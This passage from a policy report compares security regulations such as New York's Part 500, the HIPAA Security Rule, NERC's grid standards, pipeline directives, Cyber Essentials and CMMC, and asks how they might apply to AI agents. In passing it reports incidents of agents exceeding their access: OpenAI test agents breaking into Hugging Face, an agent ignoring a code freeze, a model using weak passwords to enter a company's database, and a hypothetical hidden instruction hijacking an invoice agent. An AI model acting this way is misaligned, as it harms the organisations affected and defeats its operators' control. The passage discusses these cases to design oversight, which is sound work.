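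The amendment also shows how a list of controls can become outdated. The 2017 text gave a text message to a mobile phone as an example of a second login factor. Criminals had learned to intercept these messages or take over phone numbers, and the 2023 text dropped the example. The older version had let many companies choose other controls instead of MFA. The department gave companies until November 2025 to extend MFA to everyone, more than eight years after the original rule took effect.

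Part 500 also contains an open duty, which gives it some protection against becoming outdated. Companies must update their risk assessment every year and whenever a change in technology materially changes their risk. A company that gives an AI agent access to customer accounts would presumably have to update its assessment, even though the regulation doesn't mention agents.

### Certificates that turned out to be false

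The department has fined companies for signing untrue annual statements. National Securities Corporation, a brokerage, paid $3 million in 2021 after certifying compliance for 2019 when it had not fully installed MFA. A false statement is easier to prove than inappropriate security, since the regulator needs only the signature and evidence that a required control was missing.

EyeMed, a vision insurance company, paid $4.5 million in 2022 over a mailbox that contained six years of customers' data. Nine employees had shared the login, and the mailbox had no MFA. OpenAI's agents also shared a login to the package service they misused. In August 2025 the dental insurer Healthplex paid $2 million over an email system without MFA. Healthplex had taken more than four months to report the resulting breach, although the rule allowed 72 hours.

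All three cases followed breaches, so the department caught the missing controls no earlier than the ICO would have. Its power to examine companies can still reveal problems they haven't disclosed. In 2021 a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, paid $1.5 million after an examination uncovered an unreported breach from 2019. The main benefit of a certificate would come from firms fixing problems before they sign it, but the published cases can't show how many other firms did so.

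The department applied Part 500 to AI in an October 2024 letter to the industry, which added no requirements. The letter warned about deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking, the large stores of data that AI products collect and dependence on outside suppliers, and explained which existing duties covered each risk. It recommended using forms of MFA that a deepfake can't defeat and monitoring AI products for unusual queries that might extract private data. The letter was mostly about criminals who use AI and about data that AI systems expose, and it gave much less attention to a company's own agent misusing legitimate access, as in the Replit case.

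### The health rule's "addressable" controls

The 2003 Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, divides its controls into "required" and "addressable" ones. An organisation must decide whether an addressable control, such as encryption, is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it is, the organisation must implement it; otherwise, it must record its reasons and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The same rule can therefore cover a hospital chain and a rural dentist, but an inspector who finds no encryption has to judge whether the recorded reasons are adequate.

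The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to end most of this flexibility by making nearly all the controls mandatory, in a notice it published in January 2025. The law firm Clark Hill points out that many of them, including MFA, encryption and vulnerability scanning, are already widely accepted as good practice. The government estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year.

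Health organisations objected strongly. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. In December 2025 a group of health organisations asked HHS to withdraw it in a letter, quoted by The HIPAA Journal, that called its provisions "crushing and unprecedented".

HHS had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. It moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The reclassification may be more informative than the new date. Agencies use this category when they expect no action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

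Such delays are normal. The previous major update took from July 2010 to January 2013 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Changes to the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule took longer. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS finalised them in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing them. Meanwhile, the 2003 approach remains in force, and enforcement often follows an attack. In June 2026, for example, the regulator settled with the employee health plan of Spencer Gifts, a retailer, after a ransomware investigation (HHS Office for Civil Rights, *HHS’ Office for Civil Rights Settles Ransomware Investigation with Health Plan*, 2026).

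HHS tried to write a list that would stay current. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming the sources. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, argues in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that companies would have to guess what compliance means. It would prefer that the rule name an existing set of health security practices that HHS is supposed to keep up to date.

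Naming a maintained standard in the law is a good compromise in principle, because companies can read the standard before a breach and specialists can revise it without amending the law. But it only works if someone keeps the standard current. By the association's own account, the programme it recommends has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its core documents in 2023, so a law that pointed to it today would give companies no advice written for the agents of 2026.

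### Do these duties reduce breaches?

Most of the useful research concerns American hospitals, because they face common security rules and must report large breaches. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into "substantive" adopters, which build security into daily work, and "symbolic" adopters, which install it mainly to satisfy outsiders. More security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was less effective at symbolic adopters, and the benefits of substantive adoption took time to appear.

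Angst and colleagues used traits such as size, age and ownership to infer which hospitals were pretending, without inspecting them. The "symbolic" group may therefore partly consist of hospitals with less money or fewer skilled staff. Even so, the finding fits Interserve, which had ten policies but where nobody followed up a malware alert.

Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013) used survey data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance improved actual security at hospitals whose security operations were immature, but made no difference at mature ones. This is roughly what a baseline should do, since it exists to raise the weakest performers. However, the hospitals assessed their own compliance, and a hospital that has just had a breach may judge itself more harshly.

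*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), a later paper by Kwon and Johnson, is more relevant to certificates. It studied hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which included a security review. The study matched them with similar hospitals that had not attested and compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. Deliberate misuse by insiders did not change.

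None of these studies randomly assigned hospitals to a rule, and hospitals that attest or spend more on security differ from the rest. Some invest because they have already had a breach or expect one, which makes security spending look useless or even harmful. Others comply because they are well run, which makes the rule look better than it is. Matching removes only the differences researchers can measure, and management quality is hard to measure.

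Reporting can distort the results even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals suffer 100 breaches a year and discover 40 of them. A new rule then prevents 20 breaches and improves monitoring, so hospitals discover 70% of the remaining 80. Recorded breaches rise from 40 to 56, although the true number fell by a fifth. The temporary rise in accidental breaches that Kwon and Johnson found could have the same cause, since hospitals that start looking for mistakes will find more.

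One way around the problem is to measure harm to the public instead of counting breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states that began, at different times, to require companies to disclose breaches. These laws reduced identity theft by about 6% on average. Disclosure is a different duty from security, and victims don't report every theft, but the companies subject to the laws did not control the number of thefts reported.

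For the harm formula at the start, the main lesson of this research is that compliance should not be equated with the number of signed certificates. The research gives no reliable figure for prevention, least of all for agents. The most plausible reading seems to be a modest benefit, concentrated in poorly secured organisations. The expectation that a baseline would prevent most agent failures rests on an argument about how the controls work rather than on the record of similar laws.

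### Applying the two models to agents

Article 32 already covers the invoice agent because it reads names, addresses and bank details. If a hidden instruction led the agent to forward the firm's mail to a fraudster, the ICO could compare the firm's controls with the five-country guide on agents without needing a new law. If the ICO worked at its recent pace, the firm would learn which controls had been appropriate about two and a half years later, when it would probably be using very different software.

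Part 500's requirements are quicker to determine, but its terms for users do not fit AI agents. It defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent or other person, and "agent" here means someone who acts for another. The MFA clause applies to "any individual". An AI agent is neither an authorised user in this sense nor an individual. The clauses on privileged accounts include service accounts, so they cover an AI agent with administrator powers. To cover an AI agent with an ordinary account, the regulator would have to stretch the text or amend it.

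The annual review in the list is also timed for human staff, whose permissions change when they move between jobs. The attacker at Advanced went from first login to administrator in under six hours, and OpenAI's agents gained similar control at Hugging Face in under 13 hours. A rule for agents should make permissions expire when the task ends and keep the annual review as a check on the standing rules. It should also set a deadline for responding to alerts, which neither Article 32 nor Part 500 does.

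A more basic limitation is that both laws make an organisation protect only its own systems and the data it handles. After the July breach, Hugging Face, which held users' data, would more readily have faced questions under Article 32 than OpenAI, whose agents broke in. Rewriting either law for agents would therefore require a duty to protect outsiders from the organisation's own software, not just adding "AI" to the definition of a user.

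Such a law could list the few controls that an inspector can check without knowing which model is running: a separate login for each agent, a block on unapproved outside connections, and a named person authorized to stop a run. An open duty could cover everything else and refer to a standard that some agency has the staff to maintain. New York's signed statement would be worth copying if the evidence behind it includes dated tests, because a signature alone would not have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises.

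## Power grids and pipelines: audited rules graded by consequence

North American power companies face inspections whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas data-protection regulators mostly learn about weak security after a breach. The power companies' Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are also the closest precedent for mandatory egress control and access reviews, since they require a stated reason for every connection out of an important control network and a periodic check of the accounts inside it.

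Congress provided for mandatory grid standards in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A non-profit body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes and enforces the standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve a standard or order NERC to develop a better one, but it doesn't write the text. Power companies vote on the drafts. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, records 251 votes on a recent one. This process gives the people who know the equipment a large say in the rules, which makes the rules more practical but much slower to write.

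### Grading equipment by the harm its loss would cause

CIP-002 requires each company to identify the computer systems that its part of the grid depends on and to grade them as high, medium or low impact. According to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the grade depends on what the equipment does and the risk it could pose to the grid's reliable operation. A system counts only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. The control centres that balance supply and demand across large areas are high impact, and a control centre that operates at least 1,500 megawatts of generation is at least medium. According to MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards for NERC, the company must review its grading at least every 15 calendar months. A senior manager or delegate must approve the grading.

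How strict the rules are does not depend on how sophisticated the computer is. A twenty-year-old controller that can disconnect a major substation is subject to stricter rules than a modern server that forecasts next week's demand.

### A reason for every connection

For high- and medium-impact systems on a network, CIP-005 requires an "electronic security perimeter", a boundary that traffic can cross only at controlled points. Version 7, now in force, requires the company to give a reason for each inbound and outbound permission and to deny everything else by default. The successor, NERC's *CIP-005-8*, states this rule as "Permit only needed routable protocol communications, documenting the reason". According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, FERC approved CIP-005-8 in March 2026 as part of a set of revisions for virtual machines, which take effect in July 2028.

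An inspector can check this rule by comparing the firewall's settings with the list of reasons. OpenAI's package service could have failed such a check before July 2026, because nobody could have given a good reason for letting it contact a public bug-tracking page. But a company can write "required for operations" beside every line, and the inspector then needs enough technical knowledge to disagree.

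CIP-005 also covers remote access. People connecting from outside must pass through an intermediate machine and use multi-factor authentication. The company must also be able to cut off a supplier's active connection, including one between two machines with no person involved. OpenAI lacked a similar power to halt an agent on 19 July.

CIP-004 requires the company to verify at least once every 15 calendar months that "all user accounts, user account ..." have the correct and necessary privileges, as quoted in myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 4.3*. The company must also check every quarter that each person with access has an authorisation on record, and remove a dismissed person's remote access within 24 hours. Because the 15-month review applies to accounts, it would include an AI agent's login, which New York's definition of a user does not cover. Other parts of CIP-004 assume a human, such as the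 background check covering seven years of criminal records.

CIP-007 requires logs of successful and failed logins and of detected malicious code, with alerts for the most important events. At high-impact sites, someone must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days. The reviews address the common problem of logs that nobody reads, but a 13-hour attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over long before the next review.

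| Duty | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | A recorded reason for each; block the rest | The same | Allow only necessary ones |
| Review of accounts and privileges | Every 15 months | Every 15 months if outsiders can reach the system over a network | No fixed review |
| Event logs | Keep for 90 days; review a sample every 15 days | Keep for 90 days at control centres; no fixed review | No general duty |

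Even the lowest grade requires a form of egress control. Duties that need people to keep checking start at higher grades. A law for AI agents could reasonably copy this division, because a network block costs a small firm little once it is set up, while a fortnightly log review needs staff.

### Self-reports and a $10 million settlement

NERC expects companies to report their own violations, but it also monitors compliance through scheduled audits and spot checks, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2019). It can fine a company or monitor it more closely. It considers both the number and severity of violations, and may treat many minor ones as a serious risk in themselves.

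An upcoming audit can prompt a company to find its own problems. In a case that NERC settled in April 2019, the company found ten violations while preparing for a CIP audit and reported all of them itself (NERC, 2019). Companies have no comparable deadline for finding problems when a regulator acts only after breaches.

In the best-known case, disclosed in a notice of 25 January 2019, an unnamed company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. In *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, Sobczak and Behr (2019) used industry sources to identify the company as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. The previous record penalty was $2.7 million, according to the law firm Steptoe.

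Many of the failures were mundane. Reed Smith's list includes an inaccurate inventory of systems, departures from the company's own procedure for making changes, and missing annual security training. But an inaccurate inventory undermines the other rules, since nobody reviews the accounts on a machine that isn't in the inventory. Many violations lasted a long time or recurred, according to the notice as quoted by SecureWorld (2019). One cause it listed was a "disassociation of compliance and security", which suggests that the people producing evidence for auditors worked too separately from the people protecting the network.

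According to CIO Dive, the violations dated from 2015 to 2018, the company had reported most of them itself, and it is not clear whether hackers ever got in. The total of 127 therefore partly reflects how thoroughly the company looked, and a utility with the same faults that looked less carefully would have had fewer violations on record.

The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation. If the company was Duke, the total was about 0.04% of a year's revenue, compared with about 0.6% for Capita's fine in Britain. The utility's fine was probably too small by itself to change a large utility's budget, though closer monitoring and the embarrassment of exposure may have had more effect.

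NERC tried to prevent that embarrassment by withholding the name, citing security concerns. Michael Mabee, a campaigner for grid security, objected that the public could not judge whether the regulator was doing its job. Mabee (2019), in *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!*, complained that neither NERC nor the government had acknowledged the company's name even after the press revealed it. Mabee also found that Duke had paid $5,000 in 2010 for breaking CIP standards, a history that anonymous notices would normally hide. The regulators worried that publishing a name beside a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Publishing the name after the company had fixed the weaknesses would have addressed most of that concern, but in 2020 FERC and NERC stopped releasing even redacted notices of CIP violations.

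### Which rules companies break

Because of that decision, outsiders know less about recent violations than they did in 2019. Companies then violated the CIP standards more often than any other grid rules, a former NERC executive told E&E News in *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. NERC's annual compliance reports have repeatedly listed CIP-007, CIP-004 and CIP-010, which covers changes to system settings, among the standards that companies break most often. These standards require staff to repeat small tasks across thousands of devices and accounts. A company has many chances to miss one, so a high violation count doesn't mean that these are the most dangerous rules to break.

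FERC's own audits are more current, but they cover only a few companies a year and so cannot show national rates. FERC staff published their 2026 findings on 13 October. Most of what the audited companies had in place met the requirements, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Two of the three main lessons concerned grading under CIP-002.

Some new solar, wind and battery plants were selling power before their owners had graded the computers that run them. Several owners had planned to wait until every phase of construction was finished, and one operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC. According to FERC's staff, this happened because owners misunderstood or did not know how NERC defines the start of commercial operation.

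The other grading problem involved shared control. Several operators had each rated themselves low impact, but an affiliate or outside company was monitoring and controlling all their plants from one place. Suppose four operators run 500 megawatts each. Each is well below the 1,500-megawatt line, but anyone who takes over the shared control room controls 2,000 megawatts. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that this kind of aggregation will be among NERC's security priorities for enforcement in 2027.

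The third lesson was about AI tools, which the auditors increasingly found inside the protected networks. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled their access in different ways. The auditors applied the existing CIP-004 rules on granting, reviewing and revoking access to them, so grid inspectors are already checking AI tools' permissions without a law on AI. Keirsten Brager asks in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* which updates to such a tool should reopen its access approval or even the grading of the system. The UK AI Security Institute's incident suggests that an update to a more capable model should at least reopen the approval.

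### Almost seven years to look inside the perimeter

The CIP standards focused on keeping intruders out and did not require companies to monitor network traffic inside the perimeter. FERC concluded that this left a gap, because a supplier or employee with authorised access could still introduce a threat. An intruder who got in that way could gain administrator privileges and move between machines unnoticed. An AI agent is also an insider with authorised access, and OpenAI's agents did most of their damage after getting past the first barrier.

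The new standard, CIP-015, requires companies to monitor internal traffic for unusual activity, keep the relevant data, and protect it from unauthorised deletion or changes. In effect, it adds a tamper-resistant log of the network to the logs of individual systems that CIP-007 requires. FERC cites an estimate from the US standards agency NIST that over 75% of network traffic now passes between servers, where perimeter defences don't detect it.

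According to a timeline by the security company Industrial Defender, FERC proposed the requirement in January 2022 and issued it as an order a year later. NERC submitted a standard in June 2024, and FERC approved it in June 2025. Control centres must comply by October 2028, six years and nine months after the proposal. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would fall about a thousandfold in that time.

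The first version was also too narrow. It covered only what was inside the perimeter, so it left out authentication gateways and other systems outside that control who may enter. FERC reasoned that an attacker who took over one of these systems could enter posing as a trusted user, and ordered NERC to extend the rule. Utility trade associations opposed the extension, arguing that it would strain budgets and staff and that extra monitoring would produce false alarms until people stopped paying attention. They wanted FERC to have NERC study whether attackers were really targeting these systems instead.

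FERC overruled them and approved the wider version on 10 August 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* explains that the approval did not bring any deadline forward, because the dates depend on the first version's schedule. The last duties begin in October 2031.

Some of the delay is justified, because substations are spread over wide areas and installing equipment in them can require a planned outage. Dragos, which sells network monitoring, found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed, so many utilities have little to build on. Most organisations that run AI agents could change their network settings much faster. But a legislature that copied NERC's process of drafting, voting, approval and phased deadlines would still be writing rules for agents after people had stopped using them.

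### Pipelines: from fixed measures to outcomes

Until May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had only voluntary security guidelines for American pipelines, and it did not track who followed them. That month, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline on the East Coast for about a week.

TSA responded with emergency directives. The first came within weeks and required critical pipeline companies to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator available at all times and assess their own weaknesses. The second, announced in July in TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021), ordered specific protections. The companies objected that fixed measures and deadlines suited office computers better than pipeline control equipment, which operators often cannot restart or update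 without interrupting the flow of fuel.

A year later, after extensive consultation with the industry, TSA (2022) replaced that directive with one it called "performance-based – rather than prescriptive". A company now writes its own plan for achieving the required outcomes. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) lists the outcomes required by a later version, including separation between networks, access control and continuous monitoring. But the 2023 version also added more detailed duties on testing, reporting and documentation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023).

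TSA's rewrite was partly a retreat under pressure, but it also corrected a mistake. The agency had written detailed technical orders in about two months for equipment it had never regulated in this way. Lawmakers who want to respond quickly to the agent incidents of 2026 could make the same mistake. The safest controls to prescribe in a hurry are those that work on almost any system, such as blocking outside connections by default.

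Outcome-based rules need a regulator who can judge whether each plan is adequate. That is feasible for pipelines because the directives cover few companies. PolicyRisk, summarising a TSA notice, gives an estimate of 100 companies and 80,231 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 800 hours per company, or five months of one person's work. Nobody could review a plan from every business that runs an AI agent, and the invoice firm could not spare anyone for five months to write one.

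The directives are still emergency measures, which TSA has kept in force by renewing them. TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule that November, based on the same approach. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the rule was not yet final in June 2026, more than five years after the Colonial attack, and that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow it. The proposal would cover about 293 operators, 115 of them pipelines, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. That averages about $730,000 a year per operator, though the 71 bus companies would only have to report incidents.

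### Have the rules made the grid safer?

There is little direct evidence on whether the rules work. Nobody has run the same grid without them, and successful attacks on power supplies are too rare to compare usefully before and after the rules took effect. Dragos attributes outages in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 to groups it tracks and names no comparable outage in the United States. But it also reports that one group maintains access to American electricity and telecommunications networks and that another spent part of 2025 probing American control equipment. The lack of a comparable outage could therefore mean that defences are working or that attackers are waiting for an order. Some of these intrusions may also fall outside the rules, which exclude the local distribution lines that bring power to homes.

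Mandatory rules like the grid's might not have covered the account used in the Colonial attack, which hit a sector with voluntary guidelines. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account with no second login check. CIP-005 would have forbidden this for a control network, but grid-style rules don't cover the office network. The attackers reached the company's business systems, and Colonial shut the pipeline as a precaution. Grading by consequence works only if the people doing it foresee how a failure in one system will spread to others.

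A common criticism is that companies write paperwork for auditors instead of improving security. The Duke notice supports this, as does the structure of the standards, which list the documents a company can show as evidence. Security staff who spend a week assembling records of a firewall's settings have less time to look for intruders. The best reply is that documents let auditors check controls they couldn't otherwise see, and that a firewall's actual settings are much harder to fake than a policy. Enforcement bodies also give advice beyond the minimum, though companies can ignore it without penalty. For example, *Access Management*, from the Texas enforcement body Texas RE, recommends least privilege for sensitive grid information.

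The other main criticism is that companies classify their assets to avoid duties. At first, companies decided for themselves which assets were critical. In April 2009 Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 29% of generation owners and operators had identified at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria such as the 1,500-megawatt threshold.

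Fixed criteria also gave companies a way to avoid stricter rules. A power station with two 800-megawatt units can give each unit a separate control system, so that no shared system reaches 1,500 megawatts, and both may then qualify as low impact. If the separation is real, an attacker who takes over one system can no longer shut down the whole station. The company has then reduced its duties by reducing the possible damage, which is the rule's purpose. In the shared control rooms in FERC's 2026 audits, by contrast, the separation existed only in the paperwork.

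A developer can escape the law by keeping a training run just under 10^26 operations, without making its model any safer. But when a company cuts a connection to escape a consequence grade, it usually removes some risk, provided that somebody checks that the connection is gone.

### Grading an agent by its connections

Under the grid standards, duties grow with the harm a system could do through what it is connected to. Lawmakers could set duties for AI agents the same way, rather than by a model's ability or its developer's size. For the invoice agent, a regulator could adapt NERC's 15-minute test by asking how much money the agent could send before a person had a fair chance to intervene. The table below uses invented figures, with medium impact starting at €100,000 and high impact at €10 million.

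| What the agent can do | Most it could lose in 15 minutes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Draft payments for a clerk to release | Nothing without the clerk | Low |
| Release payments of up to €5,000, one every ten seconds | €450,000 | Medium |
| The same, but the bank stops payments at €20,000 a day | €20,000 | Low |
| One supplier's agents do this for 3,000 firms, each with the €20,000 limit | €60 million | High |

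The bank's limit lowers the grade because the agent cannot change it. An instruction to the agent not to spend more than €20,000 would not count, because the agent could ignore it, as Jason Lemkin's agent ignored his freeze. The grading also gives the small firm light duties and the supplier heavy ones, because the supplier's single point of control creates most of the risk. If the regulator graded each of the 3,000 firms separately, it would repeat the mistake FERC's auditors found.

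The table does not include the model's name, so the firm would not have to know how capable the model is. It would have to grade the agent again whenever someone added a tool or raised a limit, which may happen weekly. Power stations change slowly enough for a review every 15 months, but an automatic check at each change would suit agents better. Financial losses are also easier to measure than most other harms. The agent's access to six years of emails might deserve a higher grade than its access to payments, but there is no measure for email access comparable to megawatts for a power station.

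The method does not help when the danger comes from what a model knows, since a model can explain how to make a pathogen without being connected to anything. It can also fail if regulators grade an agent only by the access its owner intended. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to reach only a package service, so they would have been graded as low impact. FERC's reasoning about authentication gateways suggests a stricter test, which would also count whatever an agent could reach by taking over the systems it is allowed to use. The package service was connected to the internet, so under this test the same agents would have had the highest grade until OpenAI closed that route.

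## Cyber Essentials and CMMC: basic controls as a condition of doing business

Power companies are few enough for a regulator to audit on a schedule. Most organisations that run AI agents are more like the invoice firm, small and too numerous to inspect. Britain and the United States have tried to reach such companies through government purchasing. A supplier that wants certain contracts must show it has the required controls, and a company that doesn't want them can ignore the rule. Britain's scheme, Cyber Essentials, began in 2014 and has five controls. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has up to 134 requirements. In July 2026 the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments, four months before it had planned to make them a general condition of contracts.

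### Five controls against common attacks

A company with a Cyber Essentials certificate should have firewalls, securely configured devices, limits on user accounts, protection against malware and up-to-date software. According to *The reality of cyber risk* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, experts chose these controls by studying past incidents. They wanted measures that stop "commodity attacks", which are common and need little skill because the tools are easy to get.

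For the basic certificate, a company answers questions about its own systems and an outside body checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the systems. A company must renew either certificate every year. The government requires certification for some contracts, particularly those that involve sensitive information.

The scheme covers only part of what an agent needs. Its access rules are a form of least privilege, since companies must remove accounts and special privileges that are no longer needed. But its firewall rules are mainly about incoming connections, and logging is not one of the five controls, so the scheme would do more to protect an agent's potential victims than to contain the agent. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database with the help of weak passwords, which Cyber Essentials has rules on.

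### What the evidence compares

The most direct test of the controls comes from Lancaster University. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) examined whether the five controls would mitigate each of 200 known software vulnerabilities. They chose the 200 at random from two years of entries in CVE, the public database of such flaws, according to *Cyber Hygiene*, a later paper from the group. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reports that the controls mitigated 131 of the 200, about two thirds.

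The British government's own evaluation cites a 2015 finding that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. This much higher figure probably includes flaws that the controls only partly mitigated, so 131 is the safer number to use.

Because this study compared flaws with and without the controls, rather than certified companies with uncertified ones, it avoids the self-selection that weakened the hospital studies. But it shows what the controls can do when a company applies them properly, and not every certified company does. It also weights every flaw equally, although attackers use a few constantly and ignore most of the others. And a database of known flaws can't contain zero-days, so the result provides little evidence of how the controls would work against agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

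The government's evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse and 516 that had never had one, and included 33 interviews and three case studies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* reports that 82% of the users were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 80% believed that they reduce their own risks. These are the opinions of people who chose to get the certificate, and they may be mistaken.

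The survey also gives a reason to doubt simple comparisons between users and other organisations. According to Computer Weekly, users expected an attack to do more damage to their finances and reputation than the others did, and officials took this as a sign that users are better informed and more concerned. Certification may have made them so, but it is at least as likely that companies that were already worried chose to apply.

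The most impressive figure in favour of Cyber Essentials appears in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech. A minister said that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and that the government could "now prove" the scheme works. But the figure compares two groups of policyholders, so it can't prove that unless the insurers adjusted for size, industry and how well each company was already run.

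As a hypothetical example, suppose that certification has no effect on claims, and that 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, then 1.9% of certified companies will claim, compared with 8.2% of the rest, so certification would appear to cut claims by 77%.

The basic certificate comes with free cyber insurance for small British organisations, which could also distort the comparison. If the insurers counted those policies, the certified group includes many companies that never sought cover and may have forgotten they have it.

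According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, a large wealth manager asked more than 2,800 independent firms in its network to certify to the Plus level, and security incidents fell by about 80%. Self-selection is less of a problem in this case because careful and careless firms all received the same request. But the 80% figure is a before-and-after comparison, and a company that organises such a campaign has probably improved its security in other ways at the same time.

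The controls very likely help against common attacks. The Lancaster result gives a reason to expect this, and the other figures all support it. How much they help is much less certain, and 92% is best treated as an upper limit.

### Ten years of voluntary uptake

In the year to March 2025, the scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates, a 19% increase in the total, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. The two numbers overlap because a company needs the basic certificate before it can get Plus. The UK has about 5.5 million private businesses, and roughly 1.4 million of them have employees. The number of basic certificates equals about 0.7% of all businesses, or 2.7% of employers. The actual shares are slightly lower because some holders are charities and public bodies.

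In the harm formula, this rule has a tiny scope. If certified companies would otherwise suffer an average share of the harm to employers, and the certificate prevented 92% of their harm, the scheme would avert about 2.5% of the total. A compulsory rule that prevented only 10% of the harm at half of all employers would avert twice as much.

The short list of controls has been easy to maintain. The 2026 update changes the questions companies must answer but keeps the same five controls, according to Bulletproof's *Cyber Essentials 2026*. But more than half of the users in the government's survey had no other outside check on their security. William Wright of Closed Door Security, who otherwise thinks the scheme clearly works, called this a possible "red flag" in CIR Magazine's *Cyber Essentials at 10*. A company that treats Cyber Essentials as a complete defence may be taking more risk than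 it realises, because the scheme is designed to stop common attacks.

### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting its suppliers' word

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Since 2016, those that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data that is sensitive but not secret, have had to meet 110 security requirements. For years the department mostly relied on the companies' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Congress then told the department to develop a better framework, which became CMMC.

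CMMC's first two levels therefore check old duties and add no new controls. The third level adds 24 requirements for the most critical information.

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not intended for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an outside firm, every three years |
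| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the outside assessment firms, argues that contractors had misreported their compliance even though they could be sued for it. It has an interest in saying so, since it would have little to do without outside assessments. But it also reports that when it had to meet the same 110 requirements, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a weakness to their managers may be reporting their own poor performance. Whoever set up the invoice firm's agent would have the same conflict.

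### Too few assessors

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were to follow a year later, and government assessments for Level 3 a year after that.

About 80,000 contractors needed outside certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August 2026, according to The Cyber AB, there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, and they had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025. At that average pace, certifying all 80,000 would take roughly 60 years.

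The pace was increasing, and some in the industry deny that there was a shortage. Summit 7, which sells compliance services, calculates in *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review* that there were enough qualified people in April 2026 for about 255 assessment teams. But to certify 80,000 contractors in three years, each team would have to finish about two assessments a week, and every Level 2 assessment covers 320 objectives. The teams would have to keep up that pace, because certificates expire after three years. Experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) estimated that the department needed thousands of assessment organisations.

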